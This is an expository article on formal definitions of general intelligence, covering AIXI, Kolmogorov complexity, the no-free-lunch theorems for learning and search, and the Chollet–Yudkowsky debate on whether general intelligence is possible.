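# Formal definitions of general intelligence and the no-free-lunch objection

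## What a formal definition of general intelligence needs

A formal definition of general intelligence is a mathematical rule for deciding how intelligent a system is, whatever it is made of and whatever tasks it faces. The best-known attempt is universal artificial intelligence, a theory that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter has developed since the late 1990s. It centres on AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could fully run. Every such attempt must address the no-free-lunch theorems, results about search and learning algorithms that people often read as proof that no learner can be good at everything. Whether they prove this depends on what "general" means and how much weight each possible problem is given.

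### Why researchers want one

Researchers in AI have never agreed on what intelligence is. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, blames this lack of agreement for circular arguments and slow progress. He compares it with the state of mathematics after Russell's paradox, a contradiction in the naive notion of a set that mathematicians resolved only by agreeing on explicit axioms. A formal, objective definition that was not centred on humans would let researchers compare rival approaches on one scale and judge the field's overall progress. Hutter wants the definition to measure degrees of intelligence, since agents can be more or less intelligent and any threshold would be arbitrary. He thinks a model of human intelligence will probably be messy, but that mathematics can completely capture ideal rational behaviour.

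Such a scale would have to cover systems that have little in common. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, list humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots with no body. Human tests do not carry over well. An IQ score places a person relative to a group of other people, and no fixed group would work for machines that may differ from one another by orders of magnitude and improve every year. Particular tasks also go out of date as signs of intelligence. Numerical calculation once seemed a hallmark of intelligence, but it is trivial for a machine.

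A definition also lets researchers prove theorems about intelligence, including theorems about what agents cannot do. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, spends a chapter on what no computable agent (one that a program could carry out) can achieve. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Hutter and Legg co-wrote, use AIXI as an upper bound on the intelligence of any system that engineers might build.

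Many current definitions refer to humans. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a five-level scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that runs from mastery of one task, such as a single game, to the full range of human cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, but they point out that this threshold moves because better tools make people more capable. In the extreme case, humans could match any superintelligence by first building one. Genewein and colleagues therefore fix the threshold for superintelligence by requiring it to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years with the technology of 2010. A definition that doesn't mention humans needs no such condition, but its proponents have to explain why a high score on it should matter.

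### Agents, environments and value

Legg and Hutter condensed definitions from psychologists and AI researchers into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." To express this mathematically, they used the framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. At each step, the agent sends an action to the environment, which returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can.

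Their small example is the Two Coins Game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before the coins settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. A correct guess earns the dollar and a wrong one earns nothing. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, and the observation is how the coins fell. With fair coins, a guess of 1 wins half the time and a guess of 0 or 2 wins a quarter of the time, so a player who knows the coins are fair should always guess 1. If each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, 2 becomes the better guess. A sensible player who doesn't know the coins' bias keeps count of the results and switches when they favor a different guess.

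Two functions describe the interaction between an agent and its environment. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards. "Always guess 1" and "keep count and switch" are both policies. An environment, written μ, gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history and the latest action. Neither definition restricts how these probabilities are produced. The policy can belong to a program or to a person pressing buttons, and the environment can change its behaviour over time because its response can depend on the whole history. The environment also includes the goal, so chess with a reward for winning and chess with a reward for losing are different environments.

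*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) questions whether all intelligent behaviour fits this framework, since systems that generate images or video often have no clear environment, goal or reward signal. An analyst can make them fit by treating the prompt as the observation, the image or video as the action and a viewer's rating as the reward. But the analyst has then supplied the rating, and a different rating would make a different environment. The framework is very broad, but someone has to specify what counts as success before it applies.

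"As much reward as it can" is still ambiguous, because rewards arrive over time. Legg compares two agents. A steady one finds a way to earn 0.5 in every cycle straight away. An explorer earns 0.1 per cycle for 90 cycles while it searches, and 1 per cycle from then on. After 100 cycles the steady agent leads by 50 to 19. After 1,000 cycles the explorer leads by 919 to 500. To rank them one has to fix how much later rewards count, and the usual method is geometric discounting, which multiplies the reward in cycle i by γ to the power i for some number γ between 0 and 1. The value of policy π in environment μ is then the expected discounted total, divided by the largest total possible:

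V = (1/Γ) · E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …], where Γ = γ + γ² + γ³ + …

Here E is the average over all possible interactions between π and μ, and dividing by Γ keeps V between 0 and 1. The steady agent's value is 0.5 for any γ. The explorer's value is 0.1 + 0.9γ⁹⁰, which is about 0.46 when γ is 0.99 and about 0.67 when γ is 0.995. The explorer ranks higher than the steady agent only when γ is above about 0.991.

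The mathematics does not determine the right γ. Legg and Hutter note that an agent with γ = 0.95 effectively looks about 20 cycles ahead, and that for any such horizon some task needs a longer one. Genewein and colleagues say that the trade-off between near and distant reward has no unique solution when a task never ends, so whoever defines the objective must choose a discounting scheme. Data cannot settle this choice, though it is a small one compared with choosing which problems to count.

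### What the agent assumes before it has data

An agent that does not know its environment has to consider several hypotheses about it. Its hypothesis class is the set of environments it considers possible, and its prior is the set of weights it gives them before it sees any data. A hypothesis ν outside the class has weight zero.

Legg works through a case with one coin, which may be double-headed, double-tailed or fair. Suppose each possibility starts with a weight of one third and the coin lands heads four times in a row. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability of four heads under that hypothesis (1 for double-headed, 0 for double-tailed and 1/16 for fair) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The double-headed coin ends with 16/17 of the weight and the fair coin with 1/17. A Bayesian predicts the next toss by averaging the hypotheses' predictions with these weights. This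 weighted average, called a mixture and written ξ, gives another head a probability of 33/34.

The result depends on both the prior and the hypothesis class. Someone who thought trick coins were rare, and gave each kind a prior probability of one in a thousand, would put less than 2 per cent on the double-headed coin after seeing the same four heads. If the coin is actually a bent one that lands heads nine times in ten, the hypothesis class doesn't include it. A tail will eventually turn up and rule out the double-headed coin, leaving all the probability on the fair coin, and no later toss can change that.

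Equal weights still involve an assumption, because they depend on how one divides up the possibilities. With three hypotheses (biased to heads, biased to tails, fair), the fair coin gets one third, but if one groups the two biased cases together, as Legg does, it gets one half. For an infinite class, equal weights are impossible, since no positive number added to itself without end gives 1.

Data alone cannot settle the matter either. Legg and Hutter give the example of continuing the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, a typical intelligence-test question. Most people answer 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers and gives 58 as the next. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour one continuation over another that fits equally well. In a Bayesian agent, the prior supplies this bias. Legg and Hutter justify a preference for 10 by Occam's razor, the principle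 of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls their search for a definition conscientious but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor.

A measure of intelligence needs weights for the same reason an agent does. To combine an agent's values in many environments into one score, somebody has to decide how much each environment counts.

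### Program length as a measure of simplicity

Hutter's programme sets the weights by simplicity, measured by the length of a computer program. Bédard's *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) credits this idea to three people who arrived at it independently: Ray Solomonoff (1964), who was interested in induction; Andrei Kolmogorov (1965), who was interested in information; and Gregory Chaitin (1966), who was interested in randomness.

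A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a device that follows a fixed procedure on a string of symbols. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other because its input includes a description of the other machine's procedure, called a program. Legg points out that an ordinary computer would be a universal machine if it had unlimited memory and never broke down, so choosing a universal machine is roughly the same as choosing a programming language. Given a universal machine U, called the reference machine, the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits (binary digits) of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop.

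A very short program can print a string of a million ones. It needs only a loop that prints "1" and a counter that stops the loop after a million passes. The program has to include the number one million, which takes 20 bits in binary. A string of a billion ones is a thousand times longer, but its program needs only ten more bits.

If you toss a fair coin a million times and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, a program can always print the result by quoting it in full, which takes about a million bits. A much shorter program would have to exploit some pattern, and a counting argument in *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2015) shows that there is hardly ever one to exploit. There are fewer than 2 to the power 999,980 programs shorter than 999,980 bits, each program prints at most one string, and there are 2 to the power 1,000,000 strings of a million bits. So fewer than one string in a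 million has a program that saves more than 20 bits. The run of a million ones is exactly as probable as any other single string. It differs in its structure, which K measures without reference to how the string was produced.

This definition would be of little use if every programming language gave a wildly different answer. The invariance theorem, which *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) attributes to Kolmogorov, limits the damage. Shen explains the proof through self-extracting archives, files that carry their own decompression program with them. Take two universal machines, U and U′. Because U′ is universal, some program q makes it imitate U. Put q in front of the shortest program for x on U, and U′ will print x. The complexity of x on U′ therefore exceeds its complexity on U by at most the length of q. The same argument runs in the other direction, so there is a constant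 c with

|K_U(x) − K_U′(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

The constant c depends on the two machines, not on x. For a million coin tosses, a translator of a thousand bits changes the measured complexity by a tenth of one per cent. For a string of ten bits, it can account for nearly all of the measured complexity. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) stresses that the theorem sets no general upper limit on c, so two machines may give very different complexities for short strings.

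Also, no program can compute K for every string. We can keep running candidate programs and finding shorter ones that print x, but an even shorter candidate may still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether it will ever stop. Shen notes a consequence of this. A string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity above 100,000 bits, but for most natural choices of machine, the usual axioms of arithmetic or set theory are too weak to prove this of any particular string.

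Environments also have complexities. Legg and Hutter number all the computable environments in a list and define an environment's complexity as the complexity of its number. This measures the complexity of the environment's rule, not of the events that follow from it. The Two Coins Game with fair coins is a simple environment because a few lines describe it, although the record of a long game would be incompressible.

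### What "general" can mean

The word "general" has at least three meanings in this literature, and an agent can be general in one sense but not in another. The coin game is enough to distinguish them. Suppose both coins are double-headed, both are double-tailed, or both are fair, and the player does not know which.

If "general" means *best on every problem*, so that no other policy has a higher value in any environment of the set, then no player is general even in this example. The player must make the first guess before seeing any evidence, and the right guess is 2 for double-headed coins, 0 for double-tailed ones and 1 for fair ones. Any first guess is therefore wrong in at least two of the three cases, and in each of those a player who happens to start with the right number does better.

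A weaker demand is to be *good on average over a stated set of problems*, which depends on how the problems are weighted. If the three cases are equally likely, a first guess of 2 (or of 0) wins with probability 5/12 and a guess of 1 with probability only 1/6. If the fair coins instead have weight 0.8 and the other two cases 0.1 each, 1 becomes the best first guess, with a probability of 0.4 against 0.3. An agent with the highest possible expected value under a given prior is Bayes-optimal for that prior. Genewein and colleagues claim only this for AIXI. It does not earn the highest reward in every environment, but no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's particular prior.

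The remaining meaning is *able to learn any problem in a set, given enough time*. For example, a player could always guess whichever number of heads has come up most often so far. Over a long game, this player's winning rate approaches the best possible one in all three cases, and for coins with any fixed bias, without anyone having to state a prior. However, the player has no guarantee about the early rounds. Legg and Hutter think this can make the standard too easy to meet, because an agent that tried a vast number of possible solutions in turn might eventually succeed without much intelligence. They want an agent to learn as quickly as the problem allows.

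The phrase "given enough time" also assumes that the agent survives its mistakes. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers "Yes" gets the note, and one who answers "No" loses it. After a dozen rounds any intelligent player is saying "Yes" every time, but in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots anyone who says it. They use the game to show that the most intelligent choice need not be the most successful one, since a dim player who never spotted the pattern might answer "No" and live. The game also contains a trap, a situation that no later action can undo. If there is a second game in which "No" is the fatal answer in round thirteen, no player can be sure of surviving both, because the first twelve rounds are the same in each.

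## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

There are two kinds of no-free-lunch theorem. One kind proves that every algorithm has the same average performance over some set of problems. The other proves that for every learner there is a problem on which it fails but some other learner would succeed. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) calls the first kind measure-relative, because an average needs a measure (an assignment of probabilities to the problems), and the second kind, which doesn't involve an average, absolute. The two kinds have different proofs and rule out different things.

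### Averages over classification problems

Classification means giving labels to inputs, for example naming the letter in an image of handwriting. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, set the problem up as follows. X is a finite set of inputs, Y is a finite set of labels, and |X| and |Y| are their sizes. A problem is a function f that assigns every input its true label. The algorithm sees the true labels of some inputs, the training data, and guesses the labels of the rest. Its error is the proportion of these unseen inputs that it gets wrong. Their theorem is a simple case of one by Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*:

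If all functions from X to Y are equally likely, every algorithm has an expected error of (|Y| − 1)/|Y| on the unseen inputs.

With two labels the expected error is 1/2, and with the ten digits as labels it is 9/10. Blind guessing does equally well.

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose u inputs are still unseen. Then |Y|^u functions agree with the training data, and all of them are equally likely. For any unseen input x, these functions split into |Y| groups of equal size according to the label they give x. The algorithm's guess for x is right for one group and wrong for the other |Y| − 1, so its chance of a mistake at x is (|Y| − 1)/|Y|. This holds for every unseen input and any training labels, so the average error on unseen inputs is also (|Y| − 1)/|Y|.

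Take three inputs, a, b and c, and two labels, 0 and 1. Eight functions are possible, which we can write as 000, 001, 010 and so on, giving the labels of a, b and c in order. If the algorithm sees that a and b both have the label 0, only 000 and 001 remain, so either guess for c is right for one of them and wrong for the other. Every other pair of labels also leaves two functions, one for each answer. So each of the sixteen possible rules for guessing the label of c from the labels of a and b is right for exactly four of the eight functions.

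In this example the algorithm makes one guess and never finds out whether it was right. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, show that feedback after every guess makes no difference. They imagine someone who gets a bowl of oatmeal on each of three mornings and predicts whether it will be tasty, knowing only whether the earlier bowls were. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule gets all three days right in one history, two days right in three histories, one day right in three and none right in one. So all the rules have the same distribution of scores, as well as the same average.

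This follows from the assumption that all functions are equally likely. That assumption is equivalent to choosing each label independently by rolling a fair die with |Y| faces, so the labels already seen carry no information about the rest. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, if every sequence of sky colours is equally likely, then after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow is as probable as a blue one.

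Cross-validation is a standard way to choose between learning algorithms. The user sets aside part of the training data, trains each candidate on the rest and keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the part set aside. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the one that makes the most. Wolpert showed that, under his uniform average, cross-validation does no better than anti-cross-validation on unseen inputs. His setting is more general than the one above because it allows identical inputs to have different labels, as when two bowls of oatmeal look the same but only one is tasty. A problem is then a probability distribution over inputs and labels, and the average gives equal weight to every way labels might depend on inputs.

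The tie disappears if inputs from the training data also count towards the error. In the example with three inputs, an algorithm that remembers the two labels it saw and guesses the third has an average error of 1/6 over all three inputs. One that reverses the two labels instead has an average error of 5/6. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that most of learning theory counts all inputs, and that Wolpert didn't because he thought error on unseen inputs was a more natural measure of how well an algorithm generalises.

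The theorem also assumes that all mistakes are equally bad, and it may not hold if they aren't. Suppose the labels are 1, 2 and 3, and the error of a guess is its distance from the true label. If all labels are equally likely, always guessing 2 gives an average error of 2/3, while always guessing 1 gives an average error of 1. The middle guess does better even though the algorithm still learns nothing from the data.

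### Averages over search problems

In a search problem, the algorithm chooses which data to collect. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of drug design, where researchers look for the mix of chemicals that cures the most patients and every trial is expensive. Formally, an unknown function f gives each point in a finite set X a value from a finite set Y. At each step the algorithm picks a point it has not tried before and sees its value. Its performance depends only on the list of values it has seen. For example, performance could be the highest value so far or the number of steps it took to reach the maximum.

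Wolpert and Macready published the search theorem in 1997. It applies to any two algorithms of this sort, any number of probes and any way of scoring the list of values. For every possible score, the two algorithms get that score on equally many functions, so their average scores are the same if all functions are equally likely. On average, an algorithm that always moves towards higher values will then find the maximum no sooner than one that always moves towards lower values.

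The theorem holds because, when all functions are equally likely, the value at an untried point is equally likely to be any member of Y, whatever values the algorithm has already found. Any particular list of m values therefore has probability 1/|Y|^m, whichever m points the algorithm tries. Toussaint (2024), in the lecture slides *No Free Lunch*, gives the same argument for any distribution in which the values at different points are independent and identically distributed. He calls the theorem almost trivial and thinks the hard part is interpreting it.

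The search theorem can hold even when some functions are more likely than others. Suppose a needle is in one of three places, A, B or C, with probability 1/3 each. A search in the order A, B, C takes one probe if the needle is in A, two if it is in B and three if it is in C, so it takes (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2 probes on average. Any other order has the same average, because the needle is still equally likely to be in the first, second or third place searched. Changing the order partway through doesn't help either, because if the first place is empty, the other two are still equally likely. If n of the |X| points are desirable and all arrangements are equally likely, finding one takes (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) probes on average, according to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. With 99 places, the average is 50 probes for one needle and 10 for nine needles.

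If we write 1 for the needle and 0 for an empty place, only the functions 100, 010 and 001 are possible here. This set is closed under permutation, meaning that rearranging the values of any function in the set gives a function in the set. Schumacher and colleagues proved in 2001 that when all functions in a set are equally likely, all search algorithms tie on every performance measure if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

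Igel and Toussaint extended this to functions with unequal probabilities and found the exact condition for a tie. A function's histogram is a count of how many points have each value, so 100, 010 and 001 share the histogram "one 1 and two 0s". A distribution is *block uniform* if any two functions with the same histogram have the same probability, though functions with different histograms can have very different probabilities. All search algorithms that never repeat a point tie on every performance measure if and only if the distribution is block uniform. The following distribution for three places is block uniform but far from uniform.

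| Needles | Functions | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 100, 010, 001 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 110, 101, 011 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 111 | 0 |

Block uniformity is enough because the values are then like a shuffled deck of cards laid face down. The histogram determines which cards are in the deck, and within a block every order of the cards is equally likely, so no way of choosing which card to turn over next is better than any other.

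To see why this condition is necessary, suppose that two functions f and g have the same histogram but different probabilities. One algorithm visits all the points in a fixed order and produces a list of values when f is the true function. Since g is a rearrangement of f, a second algorithm can visit the points in another fixed order and produce the same list when g is the true function. If this list scores 1 and every other list scores 0, the first algorithm's expected score is the probability of f and the second's is the probability of g, so their expected scores differ.

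In the literature, a free lunch is a difference in expected performance between two algorithms under a stated distribution of problems. For example, if a single needle is in A with probability 0.6, in B with 0.3 and in C with 0.1, then searching in the order A, B, C takes 1.5 probes on average and searching in the order C, B, A takes 2.5. But all algorithms tie if the performance measure is whether they find the needle within three probes, because every search does. Everitt and colleagues point out that, for a fixed performance measure, ties can occur under distributions that aren't block uniform.

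A block-uniform distribution can still contain something to learn. If there is exactly one needle, equally likely to be in A, B or C, anyone who finds A and B empty knows that it is in C. In classification, an algorithm that sees the labels of A and B and uses the rule "exactly one needle" always labels C correctly, and one that applies the rule in reverse is always wrong. In search, the same knowledge saves no probes, because the searcher still has to probe C. So this distribution allows a free lunch in classification but not in search. Toussaint's condition of independent values, though sufficient for a tie in search, is therefore narrower than block uniformity.

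A set of problems chosen at random is unlikely to satisfy the condition. With three points and two values, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of functions are closed under permutation. With four points, it is 31 of 65,535, and the share soon becomes negligible. A distribution picked at random has probability zero of being block uniform. These results tell us little about practice, because real problems aren't picked at random. In *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, Igel and Toussaint make a better argument, based on the structure of real problems. Usually some points are neighbours, and the values of neighbours are related. Suppose the ground along a path ranges in height from 0 to 9 metres and neighbouring points never differ by more than 3. Shuffling the heights can put the lowest point next to the highest, which breaks the rule, so the set of possible paths isn't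 closed under permutation. Some algorithm then has an advantage on some measure, though it may be small. Igel and Toussaint refer only to a possible "Free Appetizer".

The search theorem also requires that algorithms never revisit points. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) emphasises this condition because many algorithms in use do revisit them. Someone who looks for the needle in a random place each time, without remembering earlier attempts, needs three probes on average instead of two. The set of points must also be finite. Toussaint says that whether the theorem extends to continuous spaces depends on which probability distributions over functions one considers mathematically sound. In any case, many standard methods assume that the function is smooth, so that its value and slope at one point are a guide to its values nearby.

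### A failure for every learner

The absolute theorems do not need a probability distribution over problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss one from a 2014 textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David. The theorem belongs to statistical learning theory, which studies how many examples a learner needs in order to label new ones well. The examples are random draws from an unknown distribution, and the learner's error is the probability that it mislabels a new draw, which may be an input it has already seen. Suppose there are two labels and the number of examples is at most half the number of possible inputs. Then for every learner there is a problem on which its expected error is at least 1/4, although another learner has an error of zero on the same problem.

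The proof can be illustrated with 1,000 equally likely inputs and a learner given 500 examples. The learner has seen at most 500 different inputs, so at least half are unseen. Averaged over all possible labellings, it mislabels half of the unseen inputs, so its average error over all inputs is at least 1/4. Its expected error must therefore be at least 1/4 on some labelling. Another learner that always gives this labelling, whatever the data, makes no mistakes on it. The proof uses a uniform average over labellings only to show that a bad labelling exists, so the conclusion holds however probable the various labellings really are.

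The successful rival here hasn't learned anything, because it started with the right answer. But the theorem has a more substantial use. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) describes how it forms part of the proof of the field's "fundamental theorem", which says that a learner can master a class of labelling rules from examples exactly when the class has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "label a number 1 if it is above some threshold and 0 otherwise" can give any single number either label, but they can't give 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger, so their VC dimension is 1. If a class has no largest such set, its VC dimension is infinite. Then, however many examples the learner gets,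 the rules can label some set of inputs at least twice as large in every possible way, and the argument above applies to that set. If the VC dimension is finite, some number of examples is enough, whatever distribution they come from.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an older argument in 1963, about predicting an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. Suppose T is any computable predictor, meaning a program that takes the bits so far and always returns a guess about the next one. We can construct a sequence that T gets wrong at every bit. The first bit is the opposite of T's guess when it is given no bits, and each later bit is the opposite of T's guess when it is given all the bits before it. This sequence is computable, because a program can produce it by running T at each step and reversing the answer. Another program that uses the same procedure therefore predicts the sequence perfectly.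 Logicians call this a diagonal argument.

The defeating sequence can be very simple. Suppose T guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when there is a tie. The counts start tied, so T guesses 0 and the first bit is 1. Now 1 is more common, so T guesses 1 and the second bit is 0. The counts are tied again, and the pattern repeats. The resulting sequence is 101010…, and T guesses every bit wrong.

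Putnam added that one can always improve on T. Let T′ predict 101010… until the data break that pattern, then switch permanently to T's predictions. T′ predicts the alternating sequence without error. On any other sequence it eventually makes the same predictions as T, so it succeeds in the long run wherever T does. But T′ is also computable, so there is a computable sequence on which it fails too, and Putnam concluded that there cannot be a cleverest learning machine. The argument depends on T being computable. If it isn't, the same construction still yields a sequence on which T fails, but that sequence may not be computable, so the argument does not directly apply to an ideal predictor such as the one based on Solomonoff's universal prior.

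Belot collects results like this for five standards of success. Two concern predictors, which guess the next bit. Under the strict standard, the predictor must eventually stop making mistakes. Under the lenient one, it can keep making them forever, as long as their share of all guesses shrinks to zero. The other three standards concern forecasters, which give a probability for the next bit when the data come from a random source. For each standard, Belot considers computable and incomputable learners, and computable and incomputable sequences or sources.

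In every case Belot shows that no method succeeds everywhere its rivals do. Some of the proofs use what he calls an "evil twin", a learner that succeeds only where the original fails. For a predictor of bits, the twin always makes the opposite guess. For a forecaster, the twin gives a probability of 9/10 to whichever bit the original gives the lower probability (or to either bit if they are tied). The original gives that bit a probability of at most 1/2, so the two forecasts differ by at least 2/5. The true probability is therefore at least 1/5 away from one of them at every step, so the two can't both succeed on the same source.

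Other proofs show, as with T and T′, that for every learner there is another that succeeds in all the same cases and some further ones. Belot calls these "better-but-no-best" results. Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that they conflict with the slogan that all learning algorithms are equivalent, since T′ is better than T in the sense that it can learn everything T can and more.

### What the theorems leave open

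The averaging theorems establish ties between algorithms only under distributions with the right symmetry. For search, the condition is block uniformity. For classification, Lattimore and Hutter note that some non-uniform distributions also produce a tie, but these must satisfy symmetry conditions too. Without the symmetry, the theorems do not show which algorithm does best or by how much. Wolpert tried to go further by averaging over the possible priors, and concluded that as many favour one algorithm as favour another. But this counts all priors equally, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that we must still ask why the priors should have equal weight, just as we did for the original average.

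The importance of the absolute theorems depends on how common the bad problems are. Putnam's argument and the textbook theorem each guarantee only one. Belot compares the number of sequences on which a predictor succeeds with the number on which it fails. Under the strict standard, the successes are countable, meaning they could be put in a numbered list. Once the predictor has stopped making mistakes, its guesses determine the rest of the sequence, so each finite string of opening bits leads to only one sequence on which it is right from then on. There are only countably many finite strings but uncountably many infinite sequences, so in this sense failures vastly outnumber successes.

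Under the lenient standard, a predictor's successes and failures both form uncountable sets, so Belot compares them using topology, the branch of mathematics that studies closeness without measuring distance. The comparison can be explained with a game in which two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns adding as many bits as they like, and the second player wants the predictor to fail. On each turn, the second player can double the sequence's length with bits the predictor gets wrong, so that at least half of its guesses so far are mistakes. The share of mistakes therefore never converges to zero, whatever the first player does. When the second player can always keep the sequence out of a set, topologists call the set meagre and regard its members as extremely rare. A predictor's successes always form a meagre set. If the predictor and the sequences must both be computable, successes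 and failures are equally numerous, but Belot reaches a similar conclusion with a computable version of the same idea.

A meagre set can still have a high probability. If you toss a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads will approach one half with probability 1, yet the sequences with this property form a meagre set, because the second player could keep adding long runs of heads. Every probability distribution over infinite sequences gives probability 1 to some meagre set, a classical result that Belot uses in one of his proofs. So his comparisons do not determine how often a learner will fail. A predictor that always guesses 1 succeeds only on a meagre set of sequences, but if the data come from a source that has a 0.999 probability of producing only 1s, it will succeed with probability at least 0.999.

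## The argument from the theorems against general intelligence

Several AI researchers have used the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that nothing can be generally intelligent. The argument has four steps:

1. A general intelligence must do well over all possible problems.
2. All possible problems count equally.
3. If all possible problems count equally, every algorithm has the same average performance, and so does blind guessing.
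4. So no algorithm does well over all possible problems, and none is a general intelligence.

Only step 3 is a mathematical result, which Wolpert proved for classification and Wolpert and Macready proved for search, under the conditions described above. A similar argument covers an agent that acts in an environment for a fixed number of steps. If the environment is a table that lists an observation and a reward for every possible sequence of actions, and all such tables are equally likely, then every policy has the same expected reward, including acting at random. This is because each action extends the sequence to one the agent has never tried, so the next reward is equally likely to be any of the possible rewards, whatever came before.

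Step 1 chooses a meaning of "general" that is far more demanding than what people usually mean when they call someone a generalist. Step 2 chooses the weights. The theorems don't justify either choice, since they only describe what follows from equal weights. Step 2 also depends on how one divides up the possibilities, as with the trick coins.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, used the theorem in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He was arguing against the idea that an AI slightly better than people at designing AI would build a better one, which would build a better one still, until machines far surpassed us. Chollet wrote that there is no such thing as "general" intelligence because "no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018).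 He concluded that we can understand an intelligence only in relation to a specific problem.

Chollet also argued from observation. Go programs only play Go, an octopus's intelligence is specialized for living as an octopus, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. His own summary, which Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, describes the brain as one part of a larger system that includes the body, the environment, other people and culture. The best version of his case is that every intelligence succeeds because it fits its surroundings, and that the theorem shows why it must. This is right, since a learner that assumes nothing about its problems can't do better than guessing, but it doesn't follow that the range of problems an intelligence fits must be narrow.

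Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that our world is not a random draw from all possible worlds. He also quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called the theorem trivial and thought that using it to draw conclusions about the limits of AI was a bad sign.

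Yudkowsky's main example is predicting coin tosses. A forecaster who thinks every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely will still say 50–50 after a thousand heads in a row. Laplace's rule of succession instead assumes that the coin has some fixed bias and that every bias is equally likely. Under this rule, the probability of another head after M heads and N tails is (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is 1/2 before any tosses and 5/6 after four heads and no tails.

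We can compare the two forecasters by the probability each gives to a whole sequence of a thousand tosses. If the sequence has exactly 500 heads, Laplace's rule gives it a probability about 25 times lower than the 50–50 forecaster does. If all the tosses are heads, Laplace's rule gives the sequence a probability of 1/1,001, while the 50–50 forecaster gives it 1/2^1000, whose denominator has 302 digits. Each forecaster's probabilities sum to 1 over all possible sequences, so the average probability per sequence is the same for both. This is a no-free-lunch result, but where biased coins are at all common, Laplace's rule gains enormously at little risk.

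Yudkowsky uses examples like this to rank predictors by generality. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 is ideal for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule does about as well on that coin after a couple of hundred tosses, and can also learn any other bias. A person can spot a repeating pattern such as HTTHTTHTT, where Laplace's rule would only learn that a third of the tosses are heads. Solomonoff induction, or prediction with the universal prior, ranks highest and would learn any pattern that a program much shorter than the data can generate. Each predictor does well in more of the environments that a world like ours tends to produce than the previous one does.

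Yudkowsky treats the octopus in the same way. The part of the brain that controls movement might be like the rule that is stuck at 0.73, or like a version of Laplace's rule that starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. This version also begins at 0.73, but it can learn. If the true probability of heads is 0.07, its forecast will be about 0.13 after a thousand tosses and below 0.08 after ten thousand. Which rule the brain resembles is an empirical question. In any case, he points out, people have learned to drive cars and fly planes, which their ancestors never did, and they can walk on the Moon because the regularities they learned on Earth hold there too.

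Yudkowsky denies step 2, which Chollet takes for granted when he uses the theorem. But the evidence that our world is orderly comes from the past, and someone who gave all sequences equal weight would learn nothing from it. So Yudkowsky must assume that the order will continue, as everyone who makes plans does. He also leaves the weights unspecified. If the world is not a uniform draw, some predictors are better than others, but we cannot tell which ones just from knowing that the world is orderly.

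### General for which problems?

Majumdar (2026) makes this dependence on weights the main point of *The Relativity of AGI*. Majumdar treats "A is generally intelligent" as incomplete, like "A is to the left", until one specifies a set of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a way of scoring performance and a budget of resources such as computing time. One can ask whether the agent satisfies Majumdar's nine axioms only after specifying these. The first, breadth, requires the agent to reach a given score on a randomly drawn task with at least a given probability.

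Majumdar uses the no-free-lunch theorem against the definition of AGI as a system that can learn any task from data. All learners perform equally well when their results are averaged uniformly over all tasks, so a claim that one of them learns well must assume some other distribution. The definition "can solve any problem" includes problems that no program can solve unless someone restricts the set of problems, and then the restriction alone determines what counts as general intelligence.

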